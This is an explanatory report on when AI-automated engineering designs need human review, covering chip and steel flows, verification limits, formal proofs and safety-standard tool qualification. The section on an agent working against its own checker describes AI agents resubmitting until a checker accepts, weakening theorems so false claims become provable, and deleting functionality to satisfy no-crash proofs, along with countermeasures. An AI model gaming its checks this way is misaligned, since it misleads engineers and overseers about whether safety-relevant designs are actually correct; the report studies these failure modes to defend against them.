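# Human Review and End-to-End Automation in Safety-Relevant Engineering Design

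## What a design review does and who can do it

In a design review, someone examines an engineering design before it is built. The reviewer, usually an engineer who did not produce the design, looks for mistakes in the calculations, requirements that the designer missed or misread, and conditions of use that nobody wrote down. Engineers review bridges, jet engine parts, circuit boards and computer chips this way. Until recently the designer was also a person, who used software for single steps. AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that run other software in a loop until they reach a goal, can now do every step of designing a chip, a board or a structure. In end-to-end design, one automated process goes from a written requirement to files ready for manufacture or certification. Engineers must now decide, as they seldom had to before, whether a design whose failure could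 hurt people or destroy an expensive product may go to manufacture without a person having reviewed it.

Ordinary design flows for a chip and a building's steel frame show where people have traditionally made the decisions.

### A chip, from requirement to tape-out

A chip project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, the limits it must keep to, and how it connects to the things around it. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps after that as five European universities teach them, in the order that industry follows. Engineers model the architecture and then write the circuit in a hardware description language at the register-transfer level (RTL), which states which values the circuit stores and how they change from one clock tick to the next. They simulate it block by block, then as a whole chip with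 software running on it. Many teams also load the design into an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, to see whether it boots and communicates with real peripherals. Pezzarossa and colleagues warn that simulating the blocks successfully is necessary but not sufficient for a working chip.

Layout comes next. Synthesis software turns the RTL text into a network of logic gates, and other programs place the gates and route the wires between them, within the limits set by the factory's process design kit, a package of rules and component libraries. Four automatic checkers, programs that accept or reject a design by a fixed rule, then test the result. Design-rule checking compares the shapes in the layout with the factory's geometric rules. Layout-versus-schematic checking confirms that the drawn transistors and wires form the intended circuit. Timing analysis confirms that signals arrive in time for the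 clock, and equivalence checking confirms that the circuit still computes the same function after the tools have transformed it. The team then sends the layout file to the factory in a step called tape-out. When the chips come back, engineers test power, clock and reset first and software later. If they find a serious design error, they usually do a respin, which means correcting the design and making the chip again.

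People have made decisions at every stage of this chain. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional flow, in which each stage passes its files to the next and engineers review the handoff. They write the constraints, start the tools, read the reports and revise. Some of their judgment is encoded in scripts they wrote earlier. The most important decisions are the specification at the start and the choice to tape out at the end. Pezzarossa and colleagues found that a chip with many contributors needs one coordinator who maintains the top-level design, tracks which parts have passed verification, and manages the design freeze, the date after which nobody changes anything. They gave that job to experienced researchers or staff rather than students.

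### A steel frame, from loads to inspection

Varma's *Design of Steel Structures*, course notes from Purdue University, divides the design of a steel building into nine steps and names who carries out each one. The owner decides what the building is for. The architect draws the plans. The engineer chooses the structural framework, estimates the loads, calculates the forces in each beam and column, sizes the members and their connections, and verifies the result. A fabricator and a contractor make and erect the steel, and a building official inspects and approves it.

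The load step shows how much of the arithmetic follows fixed rules. Dead load is the weight of the building itself. Live load is people, furniture and whatever else comes and goes, and the engineer takes its minimum value from a published table according to the building's use. Since a large floor is unlikely to be full everywhere at once, the notes, which follow a 1998 edition of the US load standard, let the engineer reduce the table value L₀ for members that carry a large area:

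L = L₀ × (0.25 + 15 / √(K × A))

A is the floor area, in square feet, that the member supports, and K is a factor for the type of member. For a beam with A = 937.5 and K = 2, the bracket comes to 0.60, so a table value of 50 pounds per square foot drops to 30. The beam supports a strip of floor 25 feet wide, so the load is 750 pounds per foot of beam. The designer then works out the wind, snow and roof loads, then the forces, and then the member sizes.

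Software can already run much of this. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) uses five AI agents to interpret the requirement, analyse the structure and check it against the building code, assess the outcome, draw it and write the report. The *Building Design and Construction Handbook, Sixth Edition* lists nearly the same steps as Varma but adds a general review of the whole frame by the engineer, after the last performance check and before the final drawings.

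Several more parties then handle the steel design before construction. Under the *Code of Standard Practice for Steel Buildings and Bridges* (2022), the trade rules of the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), the owner issues the design as "released for construction", after which its essential elements should not change. The fabricator prepares detailed shop documents and sends them to the owner's representatives for design and for construction, who have 14 days to return them. Their approval confirms that the fabricator understood the design and allows fabrication to start, but the fabricator remains responsible for accurate dimensions. The designer's side has final authority over connections because, in the institute's view, nobody else has enough information to judge how a connection affects the whole structure. This arrangement dates back to at least 1927.

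Some construction work is also checked on site. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Special inspections and tests* (2023) requires the owner, not the contractor, to hire special inspectors for certain types of work, and the building official must have their final report before issuing the certificate of occupancy. The inspectors report whether the work matches the approved documents, so if the documents specify the wrong beam size and the contractor installs that beam, they will report no discrepancy.

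### Sign-off

Both flows include sign-off, the formal decision that manufacture may begin, for which a named person or body is answerable. For steel, AISC makes the structural engineer of record responsible for the structural adequacy of the design in the completed project, and the erector responsible for the safety of the erection work.

Chip engineers also use "sign-off" in a narrower sense. According to *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting chip quality from circuit code, a team can sign off and tape out once the design meets all the rules. Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, a study of AI agents that design analog circuits, counts a block as signed off when its layout passes the rule checks and still meets the specification in a simulation that includes the wiring's stray resistance and capacitance. Software can verify all of this, but a clean report does not identify who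 is accountable for the chip. Even some developers of automated design keep to the older meaning on this point. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) argues that the engineer who submits a design for certification should keep ultimate accountability for it, however much of the work the AI system did.

### Verification and validation

Every automatic check described so far compares the design with something that a person or a factory has already written down, such as design rules for a layout, a building code for a beam, or RTL text for a gate network. This is verification, which checks that a design meets its written specification. Validation checks that the specification and the design suit the real use and surroundings. NASA's systems engineering guidance distinguishes the two with questions about a finished product: "Was the end product realized right?" for verification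 and "Was the right end product realized?" for validation. NASA bases its verification tests on the approved list of requirements and runs them under controlled conditions, while it bases its validation tests on the plan for how people will use the product and runs them under realistic conditions.

A small circuit can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. An arbiter shares one resource, such as a memory, among devices that request it at the same time. *FCP* (2026), a paper on checking hardware and other artifacts that language models generate, describes an arbiter whose English specification was meant to describe true round robin, in which the device that was just served goes to the back of the queue. Two AI agents each translated the specification into formal requirements for a proof tool. Both took one ambiguous sentence literally, as an instruction to "shift the priority by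 one position".

The two rules sound alike but can divide turns differently. If only C and D of four devices, A to D, keep asking for a turn, true round robin alternates between them. Under the literal rule, first priority moves one place each turn, from A to B to C to D, and the turn goes to the first device in line that is asking. C therefore gets the turn when priority is at A, B or C, and D gets it only when priority is at D. That gives D one turn in four, half its fair share. A circuit that follows the literal rule would still pass every proof of that rule. Comparing the two translations would not have revealed the problem either, since both contained the same mistake.

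Automated tests can also catch such errors. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents write and a proof tool checks, describes an encryption routine that packed two bits into each coefficient, which was correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The routine passed its proofs but then failed tests against known correct answers for the larger versions. These tests were possible because someone outside the project had already worked out the answers. Where no such answers exist, the human's main duty, according to the paper, is to check the specification against the standard it is supposed to express.

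Beam checks have the same weakness. A live load of 50 pounds per square foot suits offices. If a tenant fills the floor with paper archives, every beam still passes the check at 50 pounds, even though the actual load is higher.

### Degrees of human involvement

With a human in the loop, a person must approve defined steps before the design process continues. With a human on the loop, a person watches the process and intervenes only when something looks wrong. In fully autonomous design, no person reviews or changes the design between the requirement and the release, although a person may well have written the requirement.

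Other writers define these terms a little differently. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define human in the loop as the capability to intervene "in every decision cycle of the system". This is weaker than requiring approval, since a person may be able to intervene but never do so, but it applies at every cycle, not only at chosen steps. Macedo's (2026) paper on software, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, is closer to engineering usage. A person in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs, while a person on the loop follows alerts or a dashboard and handles the exceptions.

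One design flow can use all of these at different steps. In Yoshioka's set-up, the human designer writes the specification, the acceptance criteria and limits such as the maximum area. One AI agent then designs the circuit, running the tools repeatedly with no person involved in the individual iterations. A second agent supervises without giving design advice, and a separate verification step repeats the layout checks and recalculates the performance from raw simulation data. The supervising agent reports milestones to the human, who may step in and so is on the loop at those points. The work ends at a circuit block without the pads that would connect it to the outside world, so nobody in the study had to decide whether to tape out.

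Other workflows involve the engineer at different points. In *DUCTILE*, a method that Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) tried at a maker of jet engine components, an agent reads the company's written procedures and prepares the data, established engineering programs do the calculations, and an engineer reviews the plan beforehand and signs off the output afterwards. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) proposes tighter control for chips, with an engineer approving or rejecting the AI's fixes and editing the RTL where necessary before the agent reruns the verification.

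These labels don't describe how good the review is. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a procedural formality. According to the publication, the person should also have the training to supervise the system and the authority to override it. It covers automated decisions about people, such as credit approvals, but the distinction also applies to engineering. An engineer who approves a layout without time to open it is in the loop but has not reviewed the layout.

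### Why the answer differs between fields

How much a human review adds depends first on how good the automatic checks are. Macedo ranks checks in five levels: a deterministic test, a fixed rule, a slower test in real use, the opinion of another AI model, and a person's approval. Only the first two can run unattended and give an answer at once. They can check much of a digital chip's layout. Checking a steel beam against a design code is just as mechanical, but it starts from loads and a framing plan that somebody chose.

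The consequences of an escaped error matter as much. An escaped error is a design error that passes every check and reaches manufacture or use. On the shared teaching chip that Pezzarossa and colleagues describe, each student block has its own reset and clock control, so a fault in one leaves the others usable. An error in a commercial chip can require a respin, and one in a building frame can injure people, which no later correction can undo. Macedo advises putting the human checkpoint on the irreversible step and leaving the routine steps alone. In the two flows above, the irreversible steps are the tape-out and the release to fabrication.

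Fields also differ in how much of the design's surroundings the designer controls. The process design kit tells a chip designer in detail what the factory can make, and the board around the chip is usually another engineer's design. Details still get missed where the chip connects to the board. The teaching chip's pins run at a low voltage, so the test board needs extra parts to connect it to ordinary 3.3-volt devices, and the team has to know this early to avoid delays in testing. The designer of a building frame has much less information. Live loads change in size and place over a building's life, and Varma notes that engineers cannot estimate them as accurately as dead loads. The designer has even less control over wind and snow.

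Some of the evidence on all this is reasoning about what a given check can guarantee. Some comes from legal and technical texts, such as the licensing rules for engineers and the standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems and electronics working correctly. Those standards also set conditions for the design tools. Records of past failures show which errors human reviewers missed, and experiments measure how many they catch. Benchmarks measure how well AI agents design. The most direct evidence comes from trials in which someone manufactured an AI system's design or submitted it for certification.

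## When an automatic check can stand in for a person

Whether a person should review a design that has already passed its automatic checks is partly a question of cost, and a small model shows the trade-off. Suppose a finished design contains a serious error with probability p. The automatic checks catch a share c of such errors, and the team fixes them. A human reviewer then catches a share h of the errors that remain. An escaped error costs L, and the review costs R. Without a reviewer the expected loss is p(1 − c)L. The reviewer removes the fraction h of it, so the review pays for itself when

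p(1 − c)hL > R

If p = 0.5, c = 0.98 and h = 0.3, half of all designs reach the checks with an error, 1% still have one afterwards, and the reviewer finds it in 30% of those cases. Review therefore prevents an escaped error in 0.3% of designs. The value of that depends on L. For a chip, an escaped error can mean buying a second set of masks, the patterned plates used to print the chip's layers. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper on an AI system that designs digital chips, estimates that a mask set costs more than 30 million dollars for N2, a leading-edge manufacturing process. In that case the review is worth 90,000 dollars. For a circuit board that costs 10,000 dollars to make again, it is worth 30 dollars. At 150 dollars an hour, this justifies 600 hours of an engineer's time for the chip and 12 minutes for the board.

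Only the mask price comes from a source. The other numbers are illustrative, and a team using the formula has to supply its own. Experiments on reviewers can measure h. The mask price probably understates L for a commercial chip, since a respin also delays the product by months.

The result is very sensitive to c because it depends on the small share of errors that the checks miss. Review of the chip is worth 9,000 dollars if c rises from 0.98 to 0.998, and 450,000 dollars if c falls to 0.90. Few teams know their c that precisely. They can estimate it by planting errors in a design and counting how many the checks find, but this only covers the kinds of errors that people have thought of.

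The formula is not enough for designs that can kill people. An engineer can include a sum of money for each death, as regulators sometimes do, but the firm that skips the review saves R while the people in the building or aircraft bear the risk. Safety rules therefore often limit how frequently a failure may occur, whatever it costs to meet the limit. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes the usual figure for civil airliners, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. It is also unclear how anyone could know that a design meets a limit this low.

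### Errors that the designer and the checks share

The formula treats c as the same for every error, but the checks have no chance of catching an error when the same misunderstanding is behind both the design and the check, as when the two AI agents misread the arbiter's specification in the same way. If one error in ten is shared like this and the checks catch 98% of the others, they miss 11.8% of all errors instead of 2%, and review of the chip is worth $531,000 instead of $90,000. That assumes the reviewer doesn't share the misunderstanding, which a reviewer who works only from the same written specification easily could.

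Software engineers studied shared errors long before AI agents existed. Some hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991; journal version 1993) show how much this approach depends on the versions failing independently. They consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, with one run per second. If the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together within an hour is about one in a hundred million. If not, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

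Experiments suggest that different versions of a program do not fail independently. In the best-known one, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

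Checks of different kinds overlap less, but it is hard to say how much less. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in its JavaScript engine: a fuzzer, which runs huge numbers of generated programs to provoke a crash, and a language model that reads the code. In six months the language model found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer 37, with an overlap of 25%. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of about 60%. At either figure, each tool finds vulnerabilities that the other misses, so adding a second check of a different kind raises c. But nobody can calculate the combined c from the two separate scores. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, reach a similar conclusion about programs written by separate teams. The evidence for some gain is clear, but experts disagree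 on its size.

In Design Conductor, the AI agents that write a circuit also write its tests, which would be a serious weakness if the tests relied only on the agents' own understanding. For a floating-point adder and an encryption core, the agents compared their circuits with software libraries that other people had written and validated, so a misunderstanding of the arithmetic would have appeared as a mismatch. This was harder for their largest design, an accelerator for language models, because the circuit used lower-precision numbers than the reference software and so gave slightly different answers. The agents had to trace each difference to its cause and decide whether it was harmless rounding or a bug. Most were acceptable compromises between accuracy and cost, but at least one was a real error in a unit that computes exponentials. A check like this no longer applies a fixed rule, because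 the designer decides what counts as a failure.

Errors in the specification are shared errors too, since the designer and the checks both start from it. The instructions for the accelerator excluded error handling. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but Krishna and colleagues name cars, drones and robots as intended uses. Somebody would need to reconsider that instruction for a version used in a car, and no test based on the instructions would fail because error handling was missing.

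### How much testing can show

Simulation shows that a design gave the right answers for the inputs tested. Design Conductor tested its adder on 918,000 inputs, some random and some chosen for their difficulty. The adder takes two 32-bit numbers, which makes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, so the tests covered about one pair in 20 trillion.

Statistics can extend the result to untried inputs if the tests are random draws from the inputs the product will meet in use. If the design fails on a share f of those inputs, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nf) and drops to 5% when nf is about 3. So n passes in a row show, with 95% confidence, that f is below about 3/n. If all of the adder's tests had been random, the bound would be about 3.3 wrong sums per million. At 896 million additions per second, that would still allow nearly 3,000 wrong sums every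 second. The real adder is probably far better, because the agents aimed at the difficult cases, but that many random tests alone couldn't show it.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in 10⁸ hours, engineers must run it for 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years, without a failure. Sharing the hours among 10,000 copies would cut this to less than four years, but by then the product is already in wide use. Butler and Finelli's example is stricter, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies would run for 114 years before the first failure.

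Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by another route. They begin with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is one half, unless the observer already had a strong belief about its reliability. Without such a belief, an observer who wants an even chance of another 10⁹ failure-free hours needs to have seen 10⁹ already. Someone who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe it before the test starts.

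Fixing bugs during testing helps less than one might expect. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the total test time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which most of the statistical models ignore.

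Littlewood and Strigini returned to this argument after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they disagree with two replies to it. Some practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether and want better engineering practice instead. Others used the argument to defend the aircraft software standard of the time, saying it was right to certify software without a demonstration of 10⁻⁹ because nobody can demonstrate that by testing. Littlewood and Strigini argue that any claim that one set of practices is safer than another is a claim about how often accidents will happen, so probability is the natural way to discuss it. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although other writers often credit them with one. They think the limit depends on the system and on the evidence its builders can collect.

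Faster computers have raised the limit on testing by letting engineers run very long tests on simulated hardware. The weak point is then the test itself, particularly whether the program that judges the answers can be trusted. This matters a great deal for AI-generated designs. An agent can easily run an enormous number of tests, but if it also wrote the rule for a correct answer, more runs won't reveal a mistake in that rule.

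The same arithmetic applies to a designer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. For someone who starts with no prior opinion, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A team whose AI system has produced 20 boards without an escaped error can put the chance of an escaped error on the next board at about 1 in 22. With 95% confidence, it can say only that the error rate is below about 14%. That may be enough to stop reviewing boards that cost 10,000 dollars to remake, but it is nowhere near enough for a brake controller. Both figures also assume that the next board resembles the first 20.

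### Exhaustive checking and proof

Sometimes a computer can try every case instead of a sample. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a program that tests a million per second finishes in 72 minutes. With two 32-bit numbers, even a billion tests per second would take 585 years. Circuits with memory are harder still to test exhaustively, since the number of possible internal states doubles with each stored bit. Formal tools reduce the problem by treating many cases at once, but they too run out of time or memory on large designs.

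Design-rule checking examines every shape in a chip layout. For the rules it covers, a clean report is therefore a much stronger result than a million clean simulations.

A machine-checked proof covers every case by reasoning instead of checking cases one by one. Someone writes a theorem, such as "for every input, the program's output is sorted", and a chain of logical steps that leads to it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this suits AI well because the checker rejects any invalid proof a language model writes, and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

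Proofs also find errors that tests miss. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* includes cases in which developers accepted a faulty change to a program and corrected it later. The project's own tests could not distinguish the faulty version from the corrected one, but a formal specification could.

Proving software correct used to take too much work for most projects. The proof of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took roughly 20 person-years. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that this was not yet possible for any problem. It is now possible for some.

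### The Anthropic and Theorem proofs

In the largest demonstration so far, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports the work, and *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail and criticises it.

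The method starts from existing fuzz tests, which are short programs that feed arbitrary bytes to a library. Developers normally run them on random inputs to see whether anything crashes. Anthropic and Theorem compiled each test together with its library into a single program for RISC-V processors, and added instrumentation that turns an illegal memory access into a crash. Software then generated a theorem stating that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proof, and Rocq's proof checker verified it.

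The no-crash proofs covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the no-crash theorem for the patched version. It found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing was unlikely to reach because they required inputs of tens of megabytes.

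These proofs can replace a human reader for the property they cover, so nobody has to read the 600,000 lines. Lim and colleagues write that people still have to trust that the theorem expresses what they mean by correct, that the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux match the real systems, and that the proof checker and the computer it runs on work properly.

The theorem is the weakest of these. Lim and colleagues show this with a small example library that reads data from a stream. Its read function should never copy more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly compares each request with the total size of the stream. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, it gets 16 bytes from beyond the end. The fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The mistake has no effect in that sequence, so the proof succeeds even though the library is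 faulty. Lim and colleagues therefore propose test programs that generate every legal sequence of calls, and they have released such programs for 29 libraries. Proofs about them are harder because the prover has to reason about sequences of any length.

Many bugs also cause no crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that software that breaks the unwritten rules of how it should behave rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. A proof that the software doesn't crash covers these bugs only where the original fuzz test happened to include a stronger condition, such as that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the same file.

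The model of the surroundings can also be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes an AI-written proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system. The proof needed about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal RISC-V model that described the processor. Gunton reports that engineers formally verified core circuits of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving cryptographically that a program ran correctly, and that others later found gaps the verification had not covered.

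Testing is still useful for formally verified software because it checks the proof's assumptions, such as whether a real compiler and real memory behave as the mathematical model predicts. *Keel* (2026), a paper on a formally verified proof checker for the Linux kernel, reports that its developers ran the checker on about 64 million deliberately damaged inputs and it never crashed. The developers note that this testing can't strengthen the proof itself.

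Unlike a test, a proof rules out the failure it covers if its assumptions hold, so the remaining probability of that failure is the probability that an assumption is false. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be untrue. Without such figures, knowing that a design has a proof isn't enough to estimate c. Much also depends on what the assumptions describe, since a processor has a precise instruction set and the ground under a building has no comparable specification.

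### An agent that works against its own checker

The cost formula assumes that the team repairs every error the checks catch and repairs it properly. An agent may instead change something and resubmit until the checker accepts the result. Suppose each attempt is wrong with probability q, and the checker accepts all correct attempts and 2% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted designs that are wrong is then

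0.02q / (0.02q + 1 − q)

If half of the attempts are wrong, 2% of the accepted designs are wrong, twice what the formula p(1 − c) gives. If the task is so hard that 99% of attempts are wrong, the share rises to 66%. The checker is as good as before, but it checks many more wrong designs for each one it accepts. This happens even if the agent isn't trying to deceive the checker. The effect is weaker if the checker always rejects the same kinds of error, and stronger if the agent uses the rejections to learn which kinds get through.

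A sound proof checker accepts practically no invalid proofs, so an agent can safely retry a proof any number of times. But the agent may still change the theorem it is proving. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, an article from a verification company, warn that an agent rewarded for a finished proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem. In one of their examples, taken from a benchmark, an AI system translated into formal logic the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

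Such mistranslations are common in the studies that Tolmach and Klaus cite. One agent produced formal statements that the software accepted in 89.5% of cases, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that other models had written, so an AI reviewer of the specification helps but does not catch every fault.

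Anthropic and Theorem faced a version of this problem, because an agent could satisfy "the program never crashes" by removing the program's functionality. They penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. Others keep the theorem statement out of the agent's reach. In *Updates*, a blog post about AI-written proofs in the proof language Lean, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends storing the bare theorem statements in a separate folder and using software to confirm that the finished proof is about exactly those statements. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the same precaution for a Lean proof that a team of agents completed in just under two weeks. A comparison program confirmed that the agents' theorem matched the version in Lean's standard mathematics library.

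The precaution works well for Fermat's theorem because mathematicians had already agreed on a short, exact statement. Engineers seldom have one. For the accelerator, Krishna and colleagues gave Design Conductor roughly a page of instructions and some reference material, and the system wrote the detailed specification itself. They found that human review was the main bottleneck, and their only remedy was for the engineers to think through the key limits on power, speed and area beforehand. Design tools can measure those quantities, but a person still has to read the rest of the specification to find out whether it is what the customer needs.

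## What functional safety standards ask of design tools and reviewers

Makers of brakes, railway signals and chemical plant controls have relied on software tools for decades. A faulty compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can put a dangerous error into a product as easily as a careless programmer can. These industries therefore wrote rules on when a project may trust a tool and who must check the result. The rules predate AI agents, but most apply to any software that produces or checks a design.

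The most general standard is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The edition in force dates from 2010 and covers safety systems that use electronics or software in any industry. Many industries also have their own standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and EN 50128 for railways, and civil aviation follows documents from the US body RTCA. Part 3 of IEC 61508, on software, also sets requirements for the tools that engineers use to develop a safety system, including design tools, compilers and test tools.

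### Safety integrity levels

The basic unit in IEC 61508 is the safety function, such as stopping a press when a hand enters it. Engineers study the hazard and give the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail dangerously. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and each lower level allows ten times as many.

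Engineers can use data on similar parts to calculate how often a part will wear out, but they can't do this for design errors, which the field calls systematic faults. EL-Sayed (2024), in a set of slides from the certification company UL Solutions titled *IEC 61508*, calculates that software would have to run for 3 million hours without a failure to show it meets the strict end of SIL 1, and ten times as long for SIL 2.

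According to IEC (2025), the draft of Part 1 of the next edition of IEC 61508, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. The standard instead prescribes how engineers must work, and the draft allows a project to consider its target achieved if it has met all the requirements. The requirements on systematic faults come from "experience and judgement from practical experience gained in industry".

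A standard can therefore specify what a project must do to claim SIL 3. It can't show that meeting these requirements will keep dangerous design errors below the SIL 3 limit, because it contains no record of how products built this way have performed. EL-Sayed similarly complains that the guidance in Part 3 lists techniques without showing which set is enough to justify safety.

### How the standards classify tools

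Tool qualification means collecting evidence that a design tool will not introduce or overlook dangerous errors. How much evidence a project needs depends on what the tool does.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes, which EL-Sayed summarises. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the running software. A T2 tool tests or verifies the design, so a fault in it can hide a defect but can't create one. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, are T2 tools. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can become part of the running software. The project has to justify its choice of tools and needs evidence that each T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation.

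EL-Sayed finds two gaps in this scheme. The evidence for T2 and T3 tools doesn't increase with the SIL, and T1 tools need no risk analysis even where their errors could affect safety. The T1 gap matters more with AI. A program for managing requirements normally counts as T1 because it only stores what people type. An AI agent that drafts the requirements has the same place in the workflow, but its mistakes go into the specification.

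ISO 26262 takes more account of what happens after the tool has run. Validas' *What Is a Toolchain?*, from a company that sells tool qualification, points to Part 8, clause 11, which requires companies to identify their tools and evaluate how each could affect safety. They do this with two grades:

- Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor miss one, and TI2 otherwise.
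- Tool error detection is TD1 if the project has high confidence that it would prevent or detect the tool's errors, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases.

The TI and TD grades together determine a tool's confidence level (TCL). A tool with TI1, or with TI2 and TD1, gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool gets TCL2 if it is graded TD2, and TCL3 if it is graded TD3. Companies can qualify TCL2 and TCL3 tools by four methods: a record of successful use, an evaluation of how the maker developed the tool, validation of the tool, or development of the tool under a safety standard. The choice depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, the standard highly recommends validation or development under a safety standard, and gives the other two methods a weaker recommendation.

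The aviation rules are similar. Under DO-254, which covers electronic hardware, a project that independently assesses a tool's output can end the tool assessment early and needs no further evidence about the tool. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on how serious a hardware failure would be, and design tools at levels A and B, the two most critical, need the most. DO-330 sets five qualification levels for software tools. A tool that could insert an error into the most critical airborne software needs the strictest level, while a tool that could only fail to detect an error usually needs the lightest. A project can skip qualification if it verifies the tool's output in the normal way.

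*Test tool qualification for functional safety*, by the test tool maker LDRA, explains the principle behind all these rules, which is that the risk from a tool is acceptable "either because the errors are few, or because they cannot impact safety". Qualification provides evidence that the errors are few. Independent checking keeps errors out of the product, so a project that checks a tool's output well needs to know little about the tool.

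The draft third edition of IEC 61508 turns this into a table. It gives each tool an impact class: TIC3 for tools that generate or transform design content and could introduce an error, TIC2 for tools that look for errors and could miss one, and TIC1 for tools whose errors matter little compared with human errors. The table then sets a minimum usage level, called TUS, from 1 to 4. A higher level requires more evidence. These are the values in EL-Sayed's slides for a TIC3 tool:

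| Safety impact (follows the SIL) | Errors detected on the tool's own input or output (TD1) | Errors detected on data derived from it (TD2) | Neither (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The slides date from November 2024, so the published values may differ.

### An AI agent that writes a circuit

Suppose a press has two sensors that detect a hand, and the press must stop if either sensor reports one. This safety function has SIL 3. An AI agent writes the circuit description and makes a mistake, so the press stops only if both sensors report a hand.

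In one version of the project, the description goes straight to synthesis and layout, and no later step would catch the mistake in it. The design-rule and timing checks don't test anything about the sensors, and equivalence checking confirms only that the gates compute the same function as the description.

In the other version, engineers who did not help write the circuit derive tests from the requirement. In one test, only one sensor signals that a hand is present. The simulated press keeps running, so the test fails and the team corrects the circuit.

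The agent is the same in both versions, but its classification is not:

| Rules | With independent verification | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | T3 | T3 |
| IEC 61508, draft third edition, SIL 3 | TIC3 and TD1, so TUS 1 | TIC3 and TD3, so TUS 3 |
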